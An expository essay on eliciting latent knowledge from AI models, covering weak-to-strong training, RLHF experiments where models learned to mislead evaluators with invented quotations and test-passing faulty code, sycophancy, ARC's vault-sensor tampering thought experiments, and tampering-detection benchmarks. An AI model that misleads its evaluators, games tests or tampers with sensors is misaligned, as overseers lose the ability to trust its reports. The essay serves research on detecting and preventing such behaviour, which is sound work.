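To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the student towards its own current guess. Let *f* be the student's probability that an answer is correct, *f*ⱼ the judge's, and *g* the student's guess rounded to 0 or 1. The new loss is

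(1 − α) · CE(*f*, *f*ⱼ) + α · CE(*f*, *g*),

where CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for putting probability in a different place from the target. This is the same as training towards a single blended target, (1 − α)*f*ⱼ + α*g*. The weight α starts at zero and climbs over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

Suppose the judge gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, but a large student leans towards calling it correct, so *g* = 1. At the start of training the target is 0.3, and the student learns from the judge what the task is. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student towards calling the answer correct even though the judge still gives it a 30% chance.

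With the smallest judge and the largest student, the extra term raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the judge less often, mostly on questions the judge had got wrong. In a handful of settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so those students repeated fewer than half of the judge's errors. Where the judge and student were close in size, the extra term helped little or did some harm.

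I don't think the 80% shows that the method prevents human simulation. The extra term strengthens the answers the student already leans towards, and on these tasks a large student mostly leaned towards the truth. When Burns and colleagues wrote the judge's opinion into every question, which made it trivial to copy, the method's average PGR dropped from around 0.8 to 0.046, with a wide margin of error. The method also requires a rough estimate of what share of the answers is correct, because it sets the rounding cut-off so that half of each batch counts as correct.

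### Correct labels on easy questions

An experimenter can try to avoid the judge's errors by training only on questions the judge gets right. One shortcut is to keep only the labels the judge is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5% to 20% and found that this helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

The cleaner version uses easy questions with true labels. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, collected school science questions, high-school and college exam questions, trivia that combines several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They sorted the questions by measures such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Then they gave a model, usually Llama-2-70b, either about ten easy examples in its prompt or 160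 easy examples to train on, and tested it on the hard questions. Their score is the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

The three terms are the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, after training on hard examples, and with no examples. The baseline is the model's own accuracy with no examples, so the model can't score well merely by being better than a weak judge.

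The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, and on the science and exam questions, easy examples in the prompt worked as well as hard ones. The SGR fell when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college-level science and mathematics, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. When Hase and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the easy training data and 20% of the hard data, training on the easy data gave better results on hard questions. An experimenter who can get only poor labels for hard questions may therefore do better to train on easy questions alone.

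This is good news about supervising models, but it is weak evidence that a model has become a direct translator. The experiments had no judge whose mistakes the model could copy, so nobody could measure copying. Some people know the answer to each hard question, so a model that predicts what a well-informed person would write would get the same scores. Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples activate an internal representation of truth that works equally well at every level of difficulty. To test one rival explanation, that the examples only teach the answer format, they used trivially simple questions in the right format. Accuracy still varied with how hard the examples were. They couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

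Results were worse in chess. Burns and colleagues trained models on the best moves in easy puzzles, judging difficulty by the ratings puzzles earn from human players. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than untrained models, or slightly worse. The labels were again correct, so copied errors can't explain this. It looks like the ordinary failure to generalise that Christiano expected in his translation experiment.

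Difficulty is only one kind of jump. *Generalization Analogies* (2023), the work of Clymer and colleagues, introduced GENIES, a set of 15 pairs of datasets in which a model learns from the first and faces the second. In one pair the model goes from history textbooks to historical fiction, in another from mathematics to persuasive arguments. Each training method gets a score called differential elicitation, where higher is better. No method consistently beat any other, and their order could reverse from one test set to the next. After training on general instructions and exam questions, two of the methods scored as follows:

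| Test set | Fine-tuning | Reading internal activations |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.10 | 0.41 |
| Survival and influence | 0.30 | 0.03 |

A tester who had tried only TruthfulQA would have picked the method that did worse on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user. In the pair that goes from short answers to long ones, fine-tuning scored 0.00 and a random baseline 0.52, perhaps because fine-tuning had taught the model to favour short answers. GENIES has no judge with recorded mistakes, so a low score shows that the model failed to carry over what it was taught, but not what it learned instead.

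### Training for a hurried person's approval

In all these experiments the judge's opinion is fixed before the student answers. When people rate a model's answers, the model can also change their opinion, because it writes the case for its answer as well as the answer itself. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what training on approval does in that situation. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on ratings described earlier.)

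In one task, the model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the other task, it wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each story answer and could consult the story. Ten students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Across 250 questions per task, both groups judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

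Training used automatic substitutes for these people. For the stories, one reward model was trained on people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and a more general one was trained on public votes on chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward went to any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

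| Before and after training | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and after training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

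The trained models invented more convincing quotations and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their programs used fewer helper functions and were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Wen and colleagues also trained control models with a reward for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often.

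These figures measure persuasion. The models changed what evaluators believed, whereas a human simulator predicts what the judge will believe. Wen and colleagues didn't record what each evaluator would have answered without seeing the model's argument, so evaluators may have already favoured some of the wrong answers. Asking them for their own answer first, as the design in the previous section requires, would have separated those answers from the ones the model persuaded them to accept.

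The story task has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens before the model in training received them. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough of the story to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the story at all. Even before the approval training, the model chose option B 88.5% of the time.

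Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but they used a newer model that could take in more text, gave it and the reward model the full story, and had the newer model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the cuts explain much of the original result, and the choice of model or prompt explains some of the rest. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or test the specific reward.

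*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique by Chandna and colleagues, includes a reply from the original team defending the design. The team said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either. They also noted that popular training software often cuts text short.

A test of honesty needs a model that knows more than its stand-in judge. But a judge with no story at all can't check anything, so the experiment has no checkable questions to train on. A model that hasn't seen the relevant pages is a worse problem, because it has no knowledge to elicit and can at best guess and argue well. I think the story results show that training on approval can make guesses more persuasive, but leave open whether a model that knew the answer would have hidden it. This objection applies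 less to the programming results, because the limit cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. However, a tight limit on program length may itself have encouraged dense code.

### Describing the judge in the prompt

Developers often know something about how their judges go wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* puts this knowledge into the prompt during training, and in use describes a better judge than any the model has met. In its main test of truthfulness, a model with seven billion parameters sees a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, which is wrong half the time, and has to tell the user "correct" or "incorrect". The reward depends on how suggestible the judge is, a number *s* drawn from between 0.5 and 1.5:

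| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model replies "correct" | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | *s* |
| Model replies "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

The training prompts give *s* as a percentage, from 33% to 100%. After training, the experimenters set it to 0%.

As the table shows, an ordinary model learns nothing useful here because, without the percentage, it can respond only to the average reward. The average of *s* is 1, so when the user is wrong, agreeing and objecting get the same average reward. With the percentage, the model can learn that objecting gets a higher reward than agreeing only when the percentage is below about 67%. Half of the training prompts therefore reward the truth, and the model has to extend that pattern down to 0%.

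| | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without the percentage | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled percentages | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with true percentages | 21.6% | 73.8% |

For the untrained model, the two figures add up to 100%, so false agreement appears to be a share of all questions, including those where the user was right. Since only half of the users' answers are wrong, 47% would then mean that the model agreed with nearly every wrong answer. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs that differed only in their random seed, and few of the runs were close to it. In three runs, the model still habitually agreed with users after training. If those three stayed in the mid-40s, the other six averaged about 10%.

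The experimenters also chose which version of each model to keep by testing the versions at 17%, another level outside the training range. The reported result is therefore somewhat better than a developer could expect if they had no way to check answers under a stricter judge.

False agreement directly measures copying in this experiment, because a suggestible judge wants to hear the user's answer. Agreement rose and fell with the percentage when the experimenters varied it. The model was adapting its answers to a description of the judge, which is what a reporter that predicts the judge would do. In effect, the model is still a human simulator under this method, but it simulates a better human.

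One-digit addition can't test whether that works for a judge who cannot understand the question. The reward for replying "incorrect" is 1 if the user is wrong and 0 if the user is right, however suggestible the judge. Whoever gives this reward has to know the sum, so a judge who couldn't follow the problem would have to give the same reward in both cases. The model has also read countless examples of people adding correctly, so it can easily imagine a judge who isn't swayed. It has read nothing by a judge who understands things no human does, and may take "an ideal evaluator" to mean the best human expert. The paper raises a similar worry, that a model may interpret the label in terms of the judges it has encountered.

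In a harder version, the experimenter would calculate the reward only from the answers of judges who can't solve the problems, and would state the judges' level of expertise in the prompt. The experimenter would then ask the model to answer at a level higher than any of the judges', and would use the true answers only for scoring.

A second experiment in the same work used articles on political topics, which have no answer key. The experimenters trained models on slanted articles labeled with their slant, then asked for an unbiased article. An automatic grader rated 64.8% of the paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for models trained without the labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so adding labels recovered less than half of the drop caused by training without them.

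### Training with no judge

Another response to bad labels is to do without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) starts from a pretrained model and a pile of unlabelled questions, and looks for a set of answers that support one another. Its version for large datasets works in rounds:

1. The model labels every question itself.
2. Where labels contradict each other, for instance by accepting two different answers to one sum, the procedure keeps the most probable consistent combination.
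3. It splits the questions into several groups, trains a copy of the model on all groups but one, and has that copy relabel the group it left out.
4. After doing this for each group, it resolves any new contradictions, merges the labels and trains the model on them.

The third step makes the labels predictable from one another. A copy trained on the other labels will tend to change any label that doesn't fit their pattern. As the process repeats, it settles on answers that are consistent with one another.

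*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) counts this among several methods that have matched fine-tuning on true labels, and offers an explanation. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of all the model's answers under the pretrained model. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one with the shortest description, given what the pretrained model already expects. The paper proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that produced the data well.

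ARC's problem comes back with that condition. If thirty of a hundred statements about health are popular myths, a doctor's labels for the hundred would be coherent, but so would those of a believer in folk remedies. If the pretraining text contains more about folk remedies than about medicine, the pretrained model may assign the believer's labels a higher probability. The training loop has no judge for the model to copy, but the pretraining text contains the beliefs of many possible judges. Matching the true labels on ordinary benchmarks shows that a method found the truth on those questions, whose right answers people have written down many times. On the political claims that Canavan and colleagues used, most of the methods followed political leaning, which shows that a method can find another coherent feature instead.

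A tester can measure copying here by choosing laypeople as the judge after the fact. The tester would collect laypeople's beliefs about each question, pick out the questions where laypeople are wrong, and check whether the relabelled answers match those beliefs.

### Why some students copy and others do not

Part of the variation comes from whether the judge's errors are random or follow a pattern that the student can learn. Burns and colleagues tested this by flipping some true labels in different ways, always to the same overall accuracy. In one set they flipped a random selection, in another the labels of the longest questions, and in another the labels a well-trained large model was most sure about. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a small model's natural errors. When the errors were random, students often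 kept improving throughout training. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to describe a judge, and two experiments with 70%-accurate judges may not be comparable.

Familiarity from pretraining matters too. Ten examples can be enough for exam questions because the model has already learned the subject and what a right answer looks like. Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer is a less familiar task. Burns and colleagues made it more familiar by first training the student to reproduce the conversations, with both good and bad replies, without labels showing which ones people had preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so a little information about quality may have leaked in.

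But familiarity can favour predicting the judge as well as reporting the truth, because large models have had so much training in predicting people. The addition experiment is a small example. The model already agreed with users before the experiment's training began, and in three runs it never stopped doing so. The encouraging finding that larger students copy less comes from experiments where the judges were small models. Burns and colleagues warn that the trend could reverse with human judges.

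The length of training also matters. The judge's labels are good enough for a student to learn the task first, and it learns the judge's particular mistakes only later. With unlimited data and plain fine-tuning, the student should copy the judge perfectly. When the gap between student and judge was large, Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall within the first pass through the data. It is hard to know when to stop without the answer key. On language questions, a student stopped when it best matched the judge's labels on held-out questions still had a PGR about 10 points lower than one stopped when its true accuracy peaked. When the student was much larger than the judge, the difference was about 15 points, and the extra loss term reduced it to about 5.

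*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives similar advice based on theory: the judge needs to be accurate and have well-calibrated confidence, and the student should not train on the judge's labels for too long. For problems where the output is a number, it also proves that under certain assumptions a student outperforms its judge by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A student that copies its judge perfectly therefore has no guaranteed gain. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, since a student can also disagree with its judge by being wrong in new ways.

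The paper checks its theory on language models and small networks, which doesn't settle whether the largest models of 2026 copy the judge more than GPT-4 did. No one seems to have published a replication on those models. A replication would be most informative if it used human judges, whose mistakes the models can predict best, and measured, at intervals throughout training, how often the student repeats the judge's errors. A single score at the end would not show whether a student was accurate early on and began repeating those errors later.

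## Getting true labels for events the judge cannot follow

The human simulator does well in training because the judge it predicts also writes the labels. If someone who knows more than the judge labels some of the hard cases, the human simulator scores worse than the direct translator. For example, in a training set of 10,000 cases, a thief might fool the person watching the video 100 times. If those 100 cases are still labeled correctly, the human simulator gets all of them wrong, while the direct translator misses only the few in which the thief also fooled the predictor.

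But a reporter can learn to predict any new source of labels instead of the old one. In a theoretical analysis, Christiano and colleagues considered three increasingly well-informed sources. For each, they found a reporter that would match all the labels and still fail later.

### The person who planned the trick

ARC's simplest source of true labels is a trusted person who operates the SmartVault by hand and tries to deceive a second person who is watching. The operator then labels the case, so the label reflects what the operator did rather than how it looked to the observer.

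Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that predicts the observer's conclusion gives the wrong answer, and training penalises it. The direct translator answers correctly as long as the predictor represents the tampering.

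ARC's counterexample is a reporter that reasons like a very patient observer, using only human concepts. It checks all 100 flaws, finds flaw 9 and matches the operator's label. It is wrong only about tricks that the predictor missed, and the direct translator is wrong about those too, so the labels cannot be used to tell the two apart. Later, the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors unknown to humans. This attack is not among the 100 flaws, and the patient reporter answers that all is well.

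Reasoning for longer takes more computation, and some inference problems are too hard for any computer, so ARC assumes only that the patient reporter reasons as well as it can. Operators might therefore devise tricks so hard to work out from the video that this reporter makes mistakes, while the direct translator avoids them by reusing work the predictor has already done.

An experimenter can test how well a reporter generalizes from operators' labels by training it on tricks from one group of operators, then scoring it on tricks from other operators and on tricks that exploit a fact withheld from every operator. The predictor must forecast the effects of the withheld fact correctly, because otherwise there is no knowledge of them to elicit. A reporter that catches the other operators' tricks but misses those that use the withheld fact has probably learned to reason within the operators'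 concepts.

### People with AI assistance

ARC next proposes giving the operator AI assistants that help people form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results, so that people can try to acquire the concepts they lack. The operator can then devise and label tricks that no unaided person would understand. For the sake of argument, ARC assumes that the assistants work as intended and describe their findings honestly.

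The objection is that assisted science might need much more computation to reach the knowledge the predictor gained through gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining model could plausibly take far more computation to train. ARC wants a solution that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the system without it. Within that limit, people may learn less than the predictor knows. A reporter that reasons with the best concepts people could reach within the limit matches every label but misses any tampering that depends on the predictor's remaining knowledge.

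An experimenter can train predictors of several sizes and record how much computation it takes to train each one. For each predictor, the experimenter would also record how much computation assistants need before the people they help can answer a fixed set of questions as well as a reporter trained on the truth. If the ratio of the assistants' computation to the predictor's stays near 1 as the predictors grow, ARC's objection is weak at those sizes. If the ratio climbs from 1.2 to 10, the objection is serious well before anyone builds a SmartVault.

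Debate is one proposed way to help the judge. Two models argue for opposing answers, and the judge decides after hearing both. Proponents hope that the argument for a false answer will contain a flaw, and that the opposing model will point to the flawed part, which must be small enough for the judge to check.

A judge's accuracy after debate is not enough to tell whether the new labels will discourage copying the judge's original answers. Suppose a judge answers 200 two-option questions and gets 80 wrong. After the debates, the judge corrects 30 of these errors but abandons 15 right answers, so right answers rise from 120 to 135. A reporter that always tells the truth disagrees with the new labels on the 65 questions the judge now gets wrong. A reporter that predicts the judge's original answers disagrees only on the 45 that changed, so training still favours it over the truthful reporter.

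In general, let *W* be the number of the judge's original errors, *c* the number debate corrects, and *b* the number of right answers it makes wrong. The truthful reporter mismatches *W* − *c* + *b* labels and the copy mismatches *c* + *b*. The truthful reporter has fewer mismatches only if debate corrects more than half of the original errors (*c* > *W*/2). Even then, a reporter that predicts the judge's answers *after* debate matches every label.

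To measure *c* and *b*, the experimenter has to record the judge's answers before and after the debate. The kind of judge also seems to matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newest experiment, found the difference stated in its title. This suggests that using a weak model in place of a human judge could make debate look less useful than it would be to people. The title of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests a better result for weak judges. The two results may not conflict, because debate could help a judge who starts with no opinion but fail to change the mind of one who starts with a wrong answer.

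### People who adopt the model's own picture

If gradient descent finds knowledge so efficiently, people could try to use that knowledge. *Imitative generalization* is a speculative proposal for doing this by changing a person's Bayes net, the diagram of variables the person reasons with. A model learns to predict how well a person, with AI help, would forecast the video after adopting each possible change. A search then looks for the change that gives the best forecasts. People adopt that change, operate the vault with their new understanding, and label the results.

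Searching for the best net and having people adopt it would defeat a reporter limited to what assisted science could discover. ARC hopes the search would add knowledge about things like transistors without changing what "diamond" and "robber" mean. In the worst case, the best net has no variables for diamonds or robbers. Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology mismatch*, an ontology being the set of things a model of the world is about. A person who adopted such a net could predict every pixel and still not know whether to label the diamond safe.

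ARC doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless, because people could study the net directly. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us its code and a way to watch ourselves in it. Discovering the rules unaided might take us tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the running code to familiar things might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. ARC still lacks the account it wants of how people would recognise the right match for any net they might receive. A naive search for a match that fits the easy cases may return the human simulator.

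An experimenter could test the Game of Life version of the problem by training a predictor on individual cells, then giving its internal variables, unlabelled and in random order, to people who know the game only through objects and block totals. These people would look for a rule that converts the variables into answers about objects. The experimenter, who knows the true answers from the grid, could count how many rules fit every easy case and how many of those fail on hard ones, and test whether people can tell which rule is right before they learn the answers. Success would show that people can find the right rule for that predictor, but not that every predictor has one.

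### Several sensors and a set of clean cases

An experimenter can use several sensors instead of a better-informed person, and hope that deception leaves traces in how the sensors agree. *Measurement tampering* means interfering with several measurements at once so that an outcome looks good when it isn't. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built four datasets for detecting it, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023).

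Each case has several yes-or-no sensor readings and a true outcome. The *trusted set* contains only simple cases, in which the readings always match the outcome. The *untrusted set* covers a wider range of cases, and its readings can be wrong. When every sensor reads yes, the case is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if it is bad. The detector can learn from the readings and from which set a case belongs to, but not from the true outcomes in the untrusted set.

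| Dataset | Good outcome | Sensors | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python list still holds a "diamond" after two programs have acted on it | Greatest shine and greatest hardness of the contents; printed description | Programs made only of simple actions |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story makes its target profit | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | Short plots in very simple English |
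| Text properties | A text meets the last condition on a list | Whether a revised version has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Lists without the additions that imitate those three features |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Results of 5 to 10 tests | Functions of at most four lines |

In one fake positive from the vault set, the robber's code removes the diamond. The protector's code has already put in a rock as hard as a diamond, fixed the shine reading at its maximum and rewritten the description to always mention a diamond. All three sensors therefore indicate that the diamond is there. In the programming set, a function meant to add two numbers doubles the first one instead. It passes tests that add 1 to 1 and 2 to 2, but fails on almost all other inputs.

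In the text dataset, each condition on a list triggers certain revisions, and the last condition triggers all three features that the sensors detect. Other conditions can trigger similar revisions, so a text may show all three features without meeting the last condition.

Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to predict the sensor readings from the text of each case. This model corresponds to ARC's predictor, and a classifier built from it corresponds to the reporter. A classifier that learns "all the sensors will read yes" makes the human simulator's mistake, because it reports what an overseer who trusts the sensors would believe.

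The benchmark score is a detector's AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. The score excludes cases with any negative sensor reading, since no overseer would mistake them for a success. A classifier that tracks only whether all the sensors read positive can't separate real positives from fake ones, so it scores around 0.5.

### How the detectors work

The simplest approach fine-tunes a model on the trusted set and hopes that it has learned the outcome and not the readings. Another fine-tunes on all the readings and hopes that the model is less confident when something strange is going on. These are the baselines. Roger and colleagues tried several methods to improve on them, most of which train a small probe on the activations of the model that predicts the readings:

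- *Probing for evidence of tampering* relies on botched attempts. If one sensor reads yes and another no, somebody may have tampered with only some of them. The probe learns to separate such cases from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also recognise tampering that succeeded.
- *Dirtiness probing* learns to separate trusted cases with all-positive readings from untrusted ones. It has no information about which untrusted positives are fake, but the fake ones may be further from normal.
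- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information that all the sensors read yes, then trains a probe on the trusted set. Let *n* be the direction from the average activations of the remaining untrusted cases to those of the untrusted all-positive cases, scaled to length 1. The method replaces each activation vector *z* by *z* − ⟨*z*, *n*⟩*n*, where ⟨*z*, *n*⟩ measures how far *z* extends along *n*. The probe then has to find another feature that fits the trusted labels, possibly the true outcome.
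- *Exclusion fine-tuning* keeps training the model to predict individual sensors on every case. It trains the prediction that *all* of them will read yes only on trusted cases and on untrusted cases with a negative reading. The model therefore never learns to predict "all yes" by recognising successful tampering.

Exclusion fine-tuning draws on an idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The idea is to find the normal reason the diamond appears to stay in the vault when nobody tampers with the sensors, and then check whether the same reason applies to a new case.

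Roger and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary robot that understands only how the predictor works on trusted cases. The robot follows the predictor's calculation of the first sensor reading and has to guess the others. If the calculation includes a step the robot recognises as "the diamond is there", it expects the other sensors to read yes. If the predictor reaches the same reading by an unfamiliar route, the robot can't tell what the other sensors will read, and this uncertainty is the warning sign.

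### What the detectors caught

| Dataset | AUROC for predicting the readings | Best method for separating real from fake |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93–0.97 | Evidence of tampering, at 0.93 |
| Generated stories | 0.91–0.92 | Evidence of tampering, well short of a probe trained on true outcomes |
| Text properties | 0.75–0.84 | Evidence of tampering, well short of a probe trained on true outcomes |
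| Function correctness | 0.77–0.80 | Nothing clearly better than the baselines |

On the vault set, dirtiness probing scored 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89. Four methods beat the baselines there, but Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about whether these methods came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes. They write in one passage that none did and in another that all four did.

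The vault detectors also worked about as well on kinds of action that Roger and colleagues had kept out of training. When the researchers replaced the Python keywords and symbols with random letters, the model still predicted the readings almost as well, and the detectors' scores hardly changed. The detectors therefore weren't relying much on what the model had already learned about Python. They may instead have relied on regularities in how the researchers generated the programs, because people wrote all the action templates by hand.

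A developer who uses a detector also has to set a threshold for separating real positives from fake ones without true labels. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores, took the lower one to be the fake positives, and set a threshold meant to let 5% of them through. The evidence probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. The method depends on the scores falling into two clear groups, but several kinds of tampering could produce several groups.

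A good score also doesn't confirm the theory behind a method. When Roger and colleagues dropped the half of exclusion fine-tuning that trains on individual sensors, the score was 0.90, compared with 0.89 for the full method. Their explanation for why the method should work depends on both halves, so something else probably accounts for the result.

In a variant of the stories, Roger and colleagues added a passage to each one stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The evidence probe failed on this variant, apparently because it had learned "the auditor will find evidence" instead of "tampering happened". Both are true when tampering is botched, but only the second is true when it succeeds. The probe was predicting what the auditor would find, even though no auditor had written its labels. Training a whole model to recognise the evidence, without first training it to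 predict the readings, worked much better, and some versions reached 0.90 to 0.95.

The poor results on programs are harder to interpret. The model was bad at predicting which tests would pass, so it may have had little knowledge to elicit. A program can also pass some tests and fail others because of an unintentional bug, so mixed test results are weak evidence of tampering.

The labels can be wrong too, because GPT-4 wrote the reference solutions for most of the programming problems, and the researchers ran those solutions to get the expected test results. A wrong reference solution passes its own tests and counts as correct. Roger and colleagues estimate that the error rate is below 5%. If 5% of the programs labeled as real positives were wrong, and a perfect detector scored them like other wrong programs, its measured AUROC would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.975.

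In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "truth" about the profit, so a reporter that predicts what GPT-4 would conclude from the story would get a perfect score. The vault gives more reliable labels, because running the code determines where the diamond is.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering in these datasets themselves and kept the cases fixed, so no system was learning to avoid the detector. In real training, a developer would use the detector's output as part of the reward, and the system would be rewarded for any tampering that got past it. An AUROC of 0.93 on fixed cases could fall quickly as a result. As a next experiment, Roger and colleagues suggest training a system that has an incentive to tamper and seeing whether the detector stops it.

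The vault's validation set also leaves out cases in which the diamond is safe but at least one sensor would have read yes even if the diamond were gone. These cases matter if outsiders, as well as the AI, might interfere with the sensors. An AI that protects the sensors from a hacker and an AI that fools them may both leave signs of an attack, so a tampering detector could penalise the AI that protected them.

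Roger and colleagues think that detecting tampering is easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, since failed attempts leave evidence and real successes make the sensors agree for the usual reason. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, they compare it to training a large model on a small model's labels and expect tampering detection, the narrower problem, to be more tractable. Even a perfect detector would help only where honest sensors could settle the question. Meters can show whether a power plant is generating electricity, but there may be nothing to put a sensor on when the task is research whose value nobody can recognise until it is finished.

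In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues later tried to do without the untrusted readings. They train two classifiers that both fit the labelled cases, then look for unlabelled cases on which the two already lean toward different answers. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled cases and the researchers assume that the two concepts differ on at least 10% of them. The method picks the 50 cases most likely to be "no" for the first classifier and "yes" for the second, and the 50 most likely to be the reverse. It trains both classifiers to be more confident on those 100 and leaves the other 900 alone. Repeating this makes the classifiers disagree more, ideally until one tracks whether the diamond is there and the other tracks what the sensors show.

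In an early trial on the tampering benchmark, this method was competitive with methods that use the untrusted readings. Choosing between the classifiers still takes a few true labels from the hard cases, which an operator could supply by staging some tricks. The assumed rate of disagreement also matters, since a version that assumed 50% did badly on six other datasets when the real rate was lower. Assuming that disagreements split evenly between the two directions would also be wrong for tampering, where sensors often read yes on a bad outcome but rarely read no on a good one. Daniels and colleagues have a variant that doesn't require an even split.

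More realistic cases are becoming available. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released MALT, a labelled collection of 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. It covers 21 models and 403 tasks, and 7,179 of the records are public. METR built it because the accuracy of monitoring systems was hard to measure without public data with known answers. A tester who uses such data for ELK should find out how the records were labelled, since a reviewer who only reads a record may miss the same things as the judge.

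### Truth that arrives later

Sometimes nobody can label a case when the model answers, but the truth comes out afterwards. A program runs against tests its writer never saw, a computer checks a proof line by line, or someone opens the vault. These checks let an experimenter score what a model claims about its own work:

1. The model finishes a piece of work.
2. The judge examines it and records an answer to each question, such as whether the program handles an empty list correctly.
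3. The model answers the same questions, without access to the judge's answers or the coming check.
4. The experimenter fixes both sets of answers and runs the check.
5. The experimenter scores the model on the questions the judge got wrong.

The questions should cover specific weaknesses as well as overall success. A model that always claims its proofs are complete will look honest whenever it is good at proofs. Asking which step of a proof is most likely to fail, or which input would break a program, gives the model a chance to report something the judge has missed.

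Hidden tests are the easiest check to run, but they miss the most faults. If a faulty program fails a randomly chosen test with probability *q*, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 2% and 100 tests, that is about 13%. The faults that the tests miss are mostly in rare cases, so the wrong labels follow a pattern, and a reporter trained on the test results learns to repeat it. The reporter then predicts the test results, as a human simulator predicts the judge's beliefs. The experimenter should therefore reserve a different kind of check for scoring, such as tests by another author or, for small programs, a proof that the code meets its specification.

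A proof checker solves most of this problem for mathematics. It confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, even when a human cannot follow the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language. If a model proves an easier theorem than the one it was asked to prove, its proof will still pass the checker, and "Did you prove what I asked?" is then a good disagreement question. A failed check does not show that a theorem is false, because a true theorem can have a flawed proof.

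Physical outcomes come closest to ARC's original problem, but people observe them only for the plans they carry out. If the reporter warns that a plan will lose the diamond and the operator cancels it, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. The experimenter would therefore discover false reassurances but not false alarms. The experimenter can correct this by carrying out a random sample of the rejected plans in a copy of the vault with nothing valuable inside.

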